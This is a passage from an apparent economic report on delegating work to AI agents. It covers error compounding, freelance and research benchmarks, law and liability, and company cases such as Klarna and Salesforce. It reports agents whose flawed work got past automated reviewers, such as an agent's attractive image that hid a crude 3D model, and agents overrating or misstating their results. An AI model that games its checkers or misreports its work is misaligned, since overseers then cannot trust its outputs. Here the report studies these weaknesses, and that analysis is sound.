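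Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users stopped paying close attention to Claude Code's requests for approval. In August 2026, the company made automatic review the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so a model screens actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had already bypassed the requests at some point or told Claude not to ask again about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

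This is the clearest case so far of human approval shrinking as Gwern predicted, though it comes from programming, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, says automatic review is safer than the way a typical user handles permission requests. In Yan's experiment, an automatic reviewer let through about 46% of the unwanted actions, no better than people reviewing actions one by one. But that experiment used a different reviewer and everyday tasks such as email and shopping, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about code.

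Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a firm test its reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many they catch. The lamp shop could add one wrong refund to every hundred requests and cancel any that its employee approved. If the employee caught 70% of them, the $5 check would be worth keeping for expensive items. If the employee caught only 5%, an error would have to cost $5,000 before the check paid for itself, and the shop would have little reason to keep it unless the law required human approval.

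## Experiments on handing whole tasks to agents

Surveys and usage records cannot show whether it is worth removing the person, because firms choose which jobs to hand over. If the lamp shop gives its agent the simple refunds and its employees the disputed ones, the agent will make fewer mistakes even if it is worse at the work. Experiments avoid this problem by giving people and agents the same work, ideally assigned at random. Their results hold only for the tasks and models tested, and a failure rate measured in late 2025 already describes an older generation of agents.

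### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent's errors are independent and it gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which the agent succeeds half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | About 69 steps |
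| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | About 693 steps |

A fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.1% is hard to notice in a single step, but it lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents can do better than this because they notice and repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share *r* of them in time, its chance of success becomes (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)^*n*. With 99% success per step, repairing four in five errors raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 82%.

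In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks to do without human help at a simulated online seller of computer parts. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the brand, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

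Agents do worse than the formula predicts if later steps are harder than early ones. If success per step is 99% for the first 50 steps and 97% for the next 50, the chance of finishing all 100 without an error is 13%, compared with 37% if the rate stays at 99%. Agents also do worse if they lose track of what they have found. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of normal-priority tickets and then described some of them as high priority.

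An error in one task can also damage other work. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts produced with an internal model, the day after releasing them. A sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

GPT-5.2, the best model that Ritchie and colleagues tested in December 2025, failed about 40% of the tasks. The average would be the same whether an agent had a 40% chance of failing each task or always completed the same 90 tasks and failed the other 60, but retrying would help only in the first case.

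The failures looked more like the second case. Strong models had largely mastered the shop's software and mostly failed when they had to infer something that wasn't stated. One customer wanted a refund because a child had used their card, and mentioned that the package had already arrived. GPT-5 found the message but didn't classify it as a return.

### Job interviews by an AI agent

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested an AI voice agent on one whole stage of real hiring, the interview. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). They randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then reviewed the interview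 and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the trial randomised 67,056 applications, of which 53,660 are in the main comparison between AI and human interviewers. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18% more applicants also started a job and 17% more were still in it after 30 days. Professional recruiters had not forecast these gains.

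The firm seems to have found more acceptable people among the same applicants, rather than making more offers because recruiters had become less strict. Jabarian and Henkel found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. Job starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, so a new employee was about as likely as before to stay for the first month.

The interview transcripts suggest why. The AI interviewed more consistently, while still responding to what each applicant said, and collected more information relevant to hiring. Jabarian and Henkel therefore expect the largest benefits where many employees do the same information-gathering job, each a little differently. A business with one experienced interviewer would have less to gain.

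The AI also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the results. Suppose a human interview takes 20 minutes and reviewing it takes 5. Handing the interview to an AI then cuts staff time from 25 minutes to 10. If the review originally took 20 minutes, doubling it would add as much staff time as the AI saved.

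In this trial, an AI agent took over the interview, but people still made the hiring decision. Demirer and colleagues' model predicts this pattern of automated work followed by a human check. The trial does not show whether PSG could profitably drop that check, and it covers only one firm, one labour market and one type of job.

An older study of customer support examined AI as an adviser. In 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, a software company gave its support staff a tool that suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 workers and found that the tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among beginners. The company introduced the tool in stages instead of assigning it at random.

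Neither study compares an assisted worker with an unattended agent, which is the comparison that matters for conversion. The lamp shop could test this by randomly assigning refund requests to employees working alone, employees with an AI tool, or an agent working unattended. It would measure wrong refunds, staff time and how many customers came back. Without the group using an AI tool, an agent may look like a large improvement when a tool would have delivered most of the gain.

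### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Human judges then compare its product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

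| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to that standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% (6 in 240) |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (38 in 240) |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% (51 in 240) |

The October 2026 score comes from Scale Labs, which runs the index with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one project behind.

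Better models explain only part of the rise. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agents ran in more capable software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one useful addition, a second agent that critiques the first one's work until the work passes its review or the budget runs out. This helps because the first agent tends to overrate its own results.

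Suppose a client lets an agent try first and hires a freelancer if it fails. This saves money only if

cost of the attempt + cost of checking it < success rate × freelancer's price

The average project in the index cost about $633. At Fable 5's success rate, trying the agent first would save money on such a project only if the attempt and the check together cost less than about $100. On a $200 project, the limit would be about $32. Fable 5's budget for the attempt alone was larger than either amount, though it didn't always use all of it. A client would therefore do better to give an agent only the projects it is likely to complete and send the rest straight to a freelancer.

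The index leaves out much of the work for which agents sell best. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, which is hard to judge on their platform, and projects that involve talking to clients, which rules out customer service. Scale Labs also publishes results for SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software tasks from public projects, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. The low scores on freelance projects are therefore weak evidence of how well agents handle refunds or write code.

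### When an AI does the checking

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace them. The center set the judge's strictness so that its scores matched human judgements of four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones.

| Model | Projects that human judges accepted | Projects that the AI judge accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
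| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the AI judge accepted every project that the humans did, at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed and 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects were below standard, so a firm that relied on this judge would have sent clients more bad projects than good ones.

GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how flawed work can get past a judge. The brief asked for photorealistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and agents are still weak at operating such programs.

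The AI judge was more useful for comparing models, because it ranked them in nearly the same order as people did. An AI critic can also improve a draft even if it isn't reliable enough to approve the final version. The result gives firms reason to be cautious about replacing human approval with automatic review, though less so in programming, where automatic tests can do much of the checking.

### GDPval and the cost of human review

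OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on smaller pieces of professional work. The tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. *GDPval* found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of the finished product, and that scores were rising at a roughly steady rate.

In the same month, October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web. They think success on those tasks shows that AI could help workers a great deal, but not whether it could complete a whole project.

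Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, think both tests are limited because their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score would not mean that agents could do the whole job. An employee at the lamp shop, for example, often has to find out what the customer wants before there is a brief to follow.

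Patwardhan and colleagues also examined whether a model under human oversight could be cheaper and faster than an expert working alone. The answer depends on what the review costs. Suppose an expert charges $400 to do a task and $100 to review a model's attempt, which costs $5. The total is $105 if the attempt is good enough and $505 if the expert has to redo the whole task.

| Attempts that are good enough | Average cost per task | Share spent on review |
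| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $425 | 24% |
| 50% | $305 | 33% |
| 90% | $145 | 69% |

At a 20% success rate, using the model costs more than having the expert work alone. At 90%, it costs almost two-thirds less, and most of the remaining cost is the review. Improving success on a test like GDPval can therefore first make a tool worth buying and then make the person who checks its work look expensive, as we would expect from Gwern's argument.

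### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has also measured how often agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. The researchers choose which of their real tasks to delegate, so this is not a controlled experiment. The Rundown AI gives the company's estimates from a report of 18 November 2026. The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks count only those that agents finished without anyone stepping in.

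| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Longer tasks failed less often than they would if errors at each step were independent. If tasks that take humans twice as long have twice as many steps, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks implies about 21% (0.46²) on the longer ones, but OpenAI found 35%. Agents may be repairing errors along the way, and researchers may also be more careful about which long tasks they delegate.

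In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

These differences matter because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose agents succeed in 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 52%. If they switch to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 68% even though the agents are no better. OpenAI's figures probably reflect both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate.

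OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measured success earlier in the year. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. If most of those were failures, the published rates were too high. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so the successes in those figures often involved human help.

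Agents can be valuable to researchers even if they fail half the time. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. A researcher can usually discard a bad result and try again, but a shop can't do that with a refund already sent to the wrong customer.

### Which failures a firm can foresee

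Of two equally accurate agents, a firm can save much more with the one whose mistakes it can predict. Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 100 of them wrong, at a cost of $100 each. If the shop knows that all the mistakes involve orders with two discount codes, it can send those 100 requests to an employee at $6 each and pay $600. If the mistakes could be anywhere, the shop can check every request for $5 each. If the checker catches 70% of the errors, the checks cost $5,000 and the 30 missed errors cost another $3,000.

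The experiments help somewhat with such predictions. OpenAI could reasonably let agents monitor training runs with less supervision than they need for inference code, though agents still fail at monitoring about one time in five. Task length is a less dependable guide. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took people longer, so a client who gave agents only short projects would still receive plenty of bad work. Agents finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

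Average success can therefore rise quickly while the failures that justify a check remain hard to predict. A new model can also make a firm's experience with the old one less useful. The Center's AI judge matched human scores on the models it was set up for, but it overestimated the success rate of the next ones by more than a factor of two. A shop that raised its refund threshold after six months without a serious mistake would be wise to lower it again when it changes models, at least until employees have checked enough of the new agent's refunds to learn where it goes wrong.

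## Law, liability, insurance and access as limits on delegation

The lamp shop lowers its refund threshold because a new agent might make mistakes. Some limits on delegation would remain even if the agent never made a mistake. A law can reserve a decision for a person, and another company can refuse to let agents use its website. The limits set by liability and insurance usually loosen as agents improve.

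### What the law reserves for a person

| Rule | Who must comply | In force in December 2026? | Least human involvement it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI systems, with related duties for the firms that use them | Not yet | Usually a person who watches and can step in (level 4) |
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation | Organisations that make important decisions about people using their data | Yes, since May 2018 | A person who really considers the decision, with exceptions |
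| California's Senate Bill 1120 | Health insurers and health plans that the state regulates | Yes, since January 2025 | A licensed professional who decides before the insurer refuses care |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, but not refunds for purchases such as lamps.

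The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank could probably comply by having trained staff monitor its credit system and reverse bad decisions, which would put a human on the loop. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient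 or efficient no longer risks counting as one.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and mainly bought time. Banks welcomed the delay, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Their relief suggests that they expected compliance to be expensive, but not necessarily that the Act had stopped them from using agents. A bank that buys software to last five years may also build in human oversight now, before the law requires it. The duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot did start in August 2026, but it doesn't require a person to check the chatbot's answers.

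Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a mortgage would qualify, but refusing a $40 refund probably wouldn't. A firm can still fully automate an important decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

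Token approval by a human does not satisfy Article 22. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass the score along.

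Article 22 of the GDPR took effect more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much it has limited the use of agents. Britain relaxed its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. If British lenders then automate many more decisions than similar lenders in the EU, that will be good evidence that the rule matters.

California's law is stricter. Health insurers may not use AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, however accurate the AI is. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's history and the requesting provider's recommendation. California already required a licensed professional to make such refusals, so the law probably mainly preserved an existing human role. It also doesn't cover employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law largely exempts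 from state insurance rules.

Requiring a person to decide doesn't guarantee that the person pays attention. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, reviewing that many claims costs about $15,000 at 1.2 seconds each and about $2.25 million at three minutes each. California's requirement to consider the patient's history in theory rules out such quick reviews, but a regulator still has to discover them.

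### Who pays for a mistake

In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare after booking a flight. Air Canada's employees later said that the airline didn't allow this. The dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

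Air Canada's defence amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*. The tribunal rejected this defence, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court, so it is more a warning to companies than a binding precedent.

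Air Canada's chatbot was a tool, since it only gave information and Moffatt made the booking. But no employee had checked its answer, so the airline faced much the same problem as a shop whose agent sends refunds without human review.

Liability changes the loss per error in the rule for when a check is worth its cost. In the earlier example, a $5 check pays for itself once an error costs more than $357. A payout of about $651 is well above that, even though the comparison ignores the difference between Canadian and American dollars. But most customers who get a wrong answer never bring a claim. If the payout were the airline's only loss, checking every answer would be worthwhile only if more than about 55% of wrong answers led to a payout.

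Liability can also make a firm count losses that would otherwise fall on its customers. When the error rate was 2% and a wrong action cost the firm $200 and its customers $1,000, the firm kept the $5 check only if it had to pay for the customers' losses too. But if a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the check prevents only $4.20 in losses on average, so even a firm that pays for all the losses drops it. Liability therefore tends to delay conversion, while California's rule applies at any error rate.

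A check may also have some legal value, because the decision in *Moffatt* depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care. A firm that can show that an employee reviewed risky answers has a better defence than one that let the chatbot answer everything. Firms could therefore keep some checks even after the errors caught no longer justify the cost.

Makers of AI agents face new liability in the EU, where member countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply product-liability rules that cover software, including AI. Someone harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wrong refund.

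### Insurance

A liability insurer normally covers some of a firm's losses, and an exclusion leaves the firm to bear those losses itself. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would include a chat assistant as well as an agent. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

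These exclusions matter less to many shops than they might seem to, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, and would not normally have paid for a wrong refund. They matter more to a company whose agent publishes a false accusation about a competitor, which the insurance might otherwise have covered.

Insurers particularly fear many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused losses at thousands of companies. If 10,000 shops use the same agent and a faulty update costs each of them $50,000, the total loss is $500 million. Better average reliability doesn't remove this risk, because even an agent that fails once in ten years can fail for all its customers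 on the same day. This risk is one of the exceptions Gwern made to his prediction.

Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering AI errors through a start-up called Armilla. The insurers pay if a system performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The buyer still bears any losses from the 5% of answers expected to be wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, links its cover to audits against its own standard for agents.

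Conditions like these encourage firms to test and monitor their agents, which they can do without approving every action. Cheap insurance could speed up conversion by protecting a firm from a rare loss it couldn't survive. There is little evidence yet that either the exclusions or the new policies have changed how many approvals firms require.

### When another company refuses access

A refund agent works mostly inside its owner's systems, but an agent that shops or books travel has to use other companies' websites, and those companies may not want it there.

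Before Perplexity released its AI browser, Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the site. The court considered Amazon's permission necessary even if the customer had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

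The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, and worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals.

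The Ninth Circuit judges were referring to legal responsibility when they called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person". In commercial terms it is an agent, because it carries out the steps itself. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' warning that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, and whether a differently built agent would be treated the same way.

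If an agent's actions count as the user's, the user may be the one who gets sued. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points to the old principle that whoever directs an agent is responsible for what it does. A lamp shop that uses an agent to order stock could therefore be responsible if the agent breaks a supplier's terms, even if the shop knew nothing about it.

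Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 18 August, FindLaw reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

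Amazon may be able to control access through contract law alone. The Ninth Circuit said its ruling did not affect Amazon's ability to do so through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite an earlier dispute in which the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the anti-hacking law. A court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

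Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the day before it filed the new complaint. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent had broken the site's conditions. They could still ask Muse what to buy but had to place the order themselves, so the block in effect turned Muse from an agent back into a tool on Amazon's site. This is unusually direct evidence that limiting access changes what an agent does, although it concerns shoppers more than businesses delegating staff work.

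Making agents more reliable would resolve only some of Amazon's objections. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, while Meta said that Muse couldn't see passwords or payment methods. But Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. A shop may not welcome an agent that always finds the cheapest suitable lamp, precisely because it serves the customer so well.

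### Advice from security agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as these countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance on agents.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026). A shop that followed this strictly might let its agent look up delivery times but not access the payment system. A passage quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* recommends putting "resilience,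 reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

Firms are not legally required to follow the joint guidance from American and allied cyber agencies, but in a case like Moffatt's, a court might consider whether a firm followed it when deciding whether the firm took reasonable care. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and urges firms to keep records of how they reduce risks.

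The guidance had no obvious immediate effect. In VentureBeat's July poll, more than two months later, 75% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed some unreviewed changes to production systems or were working towards it. The share was lower in August, but the poll did not test whether the guidance was the reason.

### Whether rules are the main brake

Human approval is common even where few rules require it, which suggests that rules are not the main reason for keeping it. Most programmers can put an agent's code into use without any law requiring a person to read it first, yet 42% of the agent users in VentureBeat's August poll expected to keep human approval for production changes. In Pan and colleagues' survey, builders ranked technical performance well ahead of compliance among their challenges. Online shops also choose to have employees confirm disputed payments, although no rule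 like California's reserves those decisions for a person.

Heavy regulation doesn't always require a person to approve each action. Stock trading is among the most regulated businesses in the United States, but programs place huge numbers of orders without a person approving each one. The rules require brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. In 2013, regulators fined Knight Capital $12 million for inadequate controls after its 2012 trading disaster. They demanded better safeguards but didn't require a person to approve every trade.

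Rules seem to matter most where a firm would otherwise gain from a mistake or leave someone else to bear the harm. A shop loses money on a wrong refund, so it has its own reason to check. But an insurer that wrongly refuses treatment may save money while the patient suffers, so under the break-even rule it has little reason to keep a doctor involved. Rules can also stop a company that is eager to delegate, as when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

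For most business software, then, unreliable agents and costly errors explain more of the remaining human approval than rules do. That could change as agents improve. Suppose a company requires human approval for 100 kinds of action, 90 by choice and 10 because of a law. If it drops 80 of the voluntary approvals as agents improve, the legally required share rises from 10% to half without any new law.

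## Companies that delegated work and companies that took it back

If agents' mistakes are the main reason firms keep people in the loop, a firm that removes its people too early should regret it and bring some back. It might go back to using AI as a tool, with employees sending every reply themselves, or it might keep the agent and hire people for the cases the agent handles badly. Only the first option reverses the change from tool to agent, but headlines tend to call both a U-turn.

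### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), a case study from a software seller, collects Klarna's reported results. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which Klarna equated to the work of about 700 full-time employees. It resolved problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for human staff, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

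At launch, Klarna listed refunds and returns among the assistant's jobs and let customers ask for a person. The assistant was therefore at about level 3 on the refund scale, though in many conversations it probably only answered questions.

Klarna's figures are hard to reconcile. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had taken 11 minutes of an employee's undivided attention, they would have filled about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of the 700 employees, which is nearly four full-time jobs. Support staff often handle several chats at once, so the 11 minutes probably measures how long customers waited for a solution. If so, the drop to 2 minutes was a gain for customers but is a poor guide to how much staff time Klarna saved.

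Klarna's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company didn't replace people who left, according to Finextra. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000. But in May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight when it organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began hiring freelance customer-service agents. It still didn't replace employees who left other roles, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first".

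Siemiatkowski denied that this was a retreat. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that he planned to give AI more customer-service work. Klarna's later figures support him. In November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, 22% more than before, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). He gave those numbers on an earnings call, where he had an incentive to sound confident. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI.

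The number of employees replaced is also an unreliable measure. The launch figures imply one employee replaced for about every 3,300 conversations a month. Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, reports about 1.3 million inquiries a month and the equivalent of 800 employees, or about one for every 1,600 inquiries. The assistant may now handle longer cases, or the counting method may have changed.

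Miller describes Klarna's present arrangement as a mixture of AI and human agents. The company gave up the hope that its AI agent could do nearly everything, and hired people for the rest. In November 2026 it also gave a small group of users an assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns (EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026)).

### Salesforce's support staff

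Salesforce made a much larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that its customer-support staff had fallen from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because of Agentforce. By then Agentforce had held about 1.5 million customer conversations, about as many as employees had over the same period, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

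If 9,000 employees had handled all 3 million conversations, each would have had about 333. The remaining 5,000 had about 300 each. The agent seems to have directly replaced human work, leaving each remaining employee with slightly fewer but perhaps harder cases. This comparison assumes that customers would have asked as many questions without the agent, but a free assistant that answers immediately may well attract extra ones.

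Salesforce's support costs fell by only 17% from early 2025, Particle News reports, while the number of support staff fell by 44%. The agent costs money to run, and Salesforce may have paid many of the 4,000 for part of the period. Benioff also said that AI was working through more than 100 million sales leads that nobody had called in 26 years, which is new work rather than work taken over from staff.

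Fewer than 4,000 people probably lost their jobs at Salesforce. Benioff said the company had shifted headcount towards sales, and Salesforce said at the time that it had moved hundreds of support employees to other departments and stopped filling vacancies. AlgeriaTech notes that the company never formally confirmed the 4,000 figure. Salesforce cut another 133 jobs in August 2026, but those cuts affected engineers more than back-office staff, so they have little to do with customer service.

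After the support cuts, Salesforce's senior leaders became less confident in language models, which strayed from the task and failed to follow complex instructions. SightsIn Plus reports that the company moved towards "deterministic" automation, in which fixed rules decide more of the steps. Fin's refund procedure already works this way when it checks the return window.

So far, Salesforce has responded to unreliable models by building more software around the agent, and its support team has stayed small. The added rules give the language model less freedom without returning work to employees. A refund can still reach the customer without anyone's approval, and a rule is easier to test than a model.

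### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer-service jobs and reversed the decision within weeks. In 2025 it introduced a voice bot to triage incoming calls, so that the bot could deal with simple requests and leave staff free for harder ones (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). At the end of July the bank announced that it no longer needed the 45 jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (ITPro).

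The cut looks too large even on the bank's own figure. Forty-five people on 38-hour weeks work a total of 1,710 hours a week, so 2,000 calls would fill that time only if each lasted about 51 minutes.

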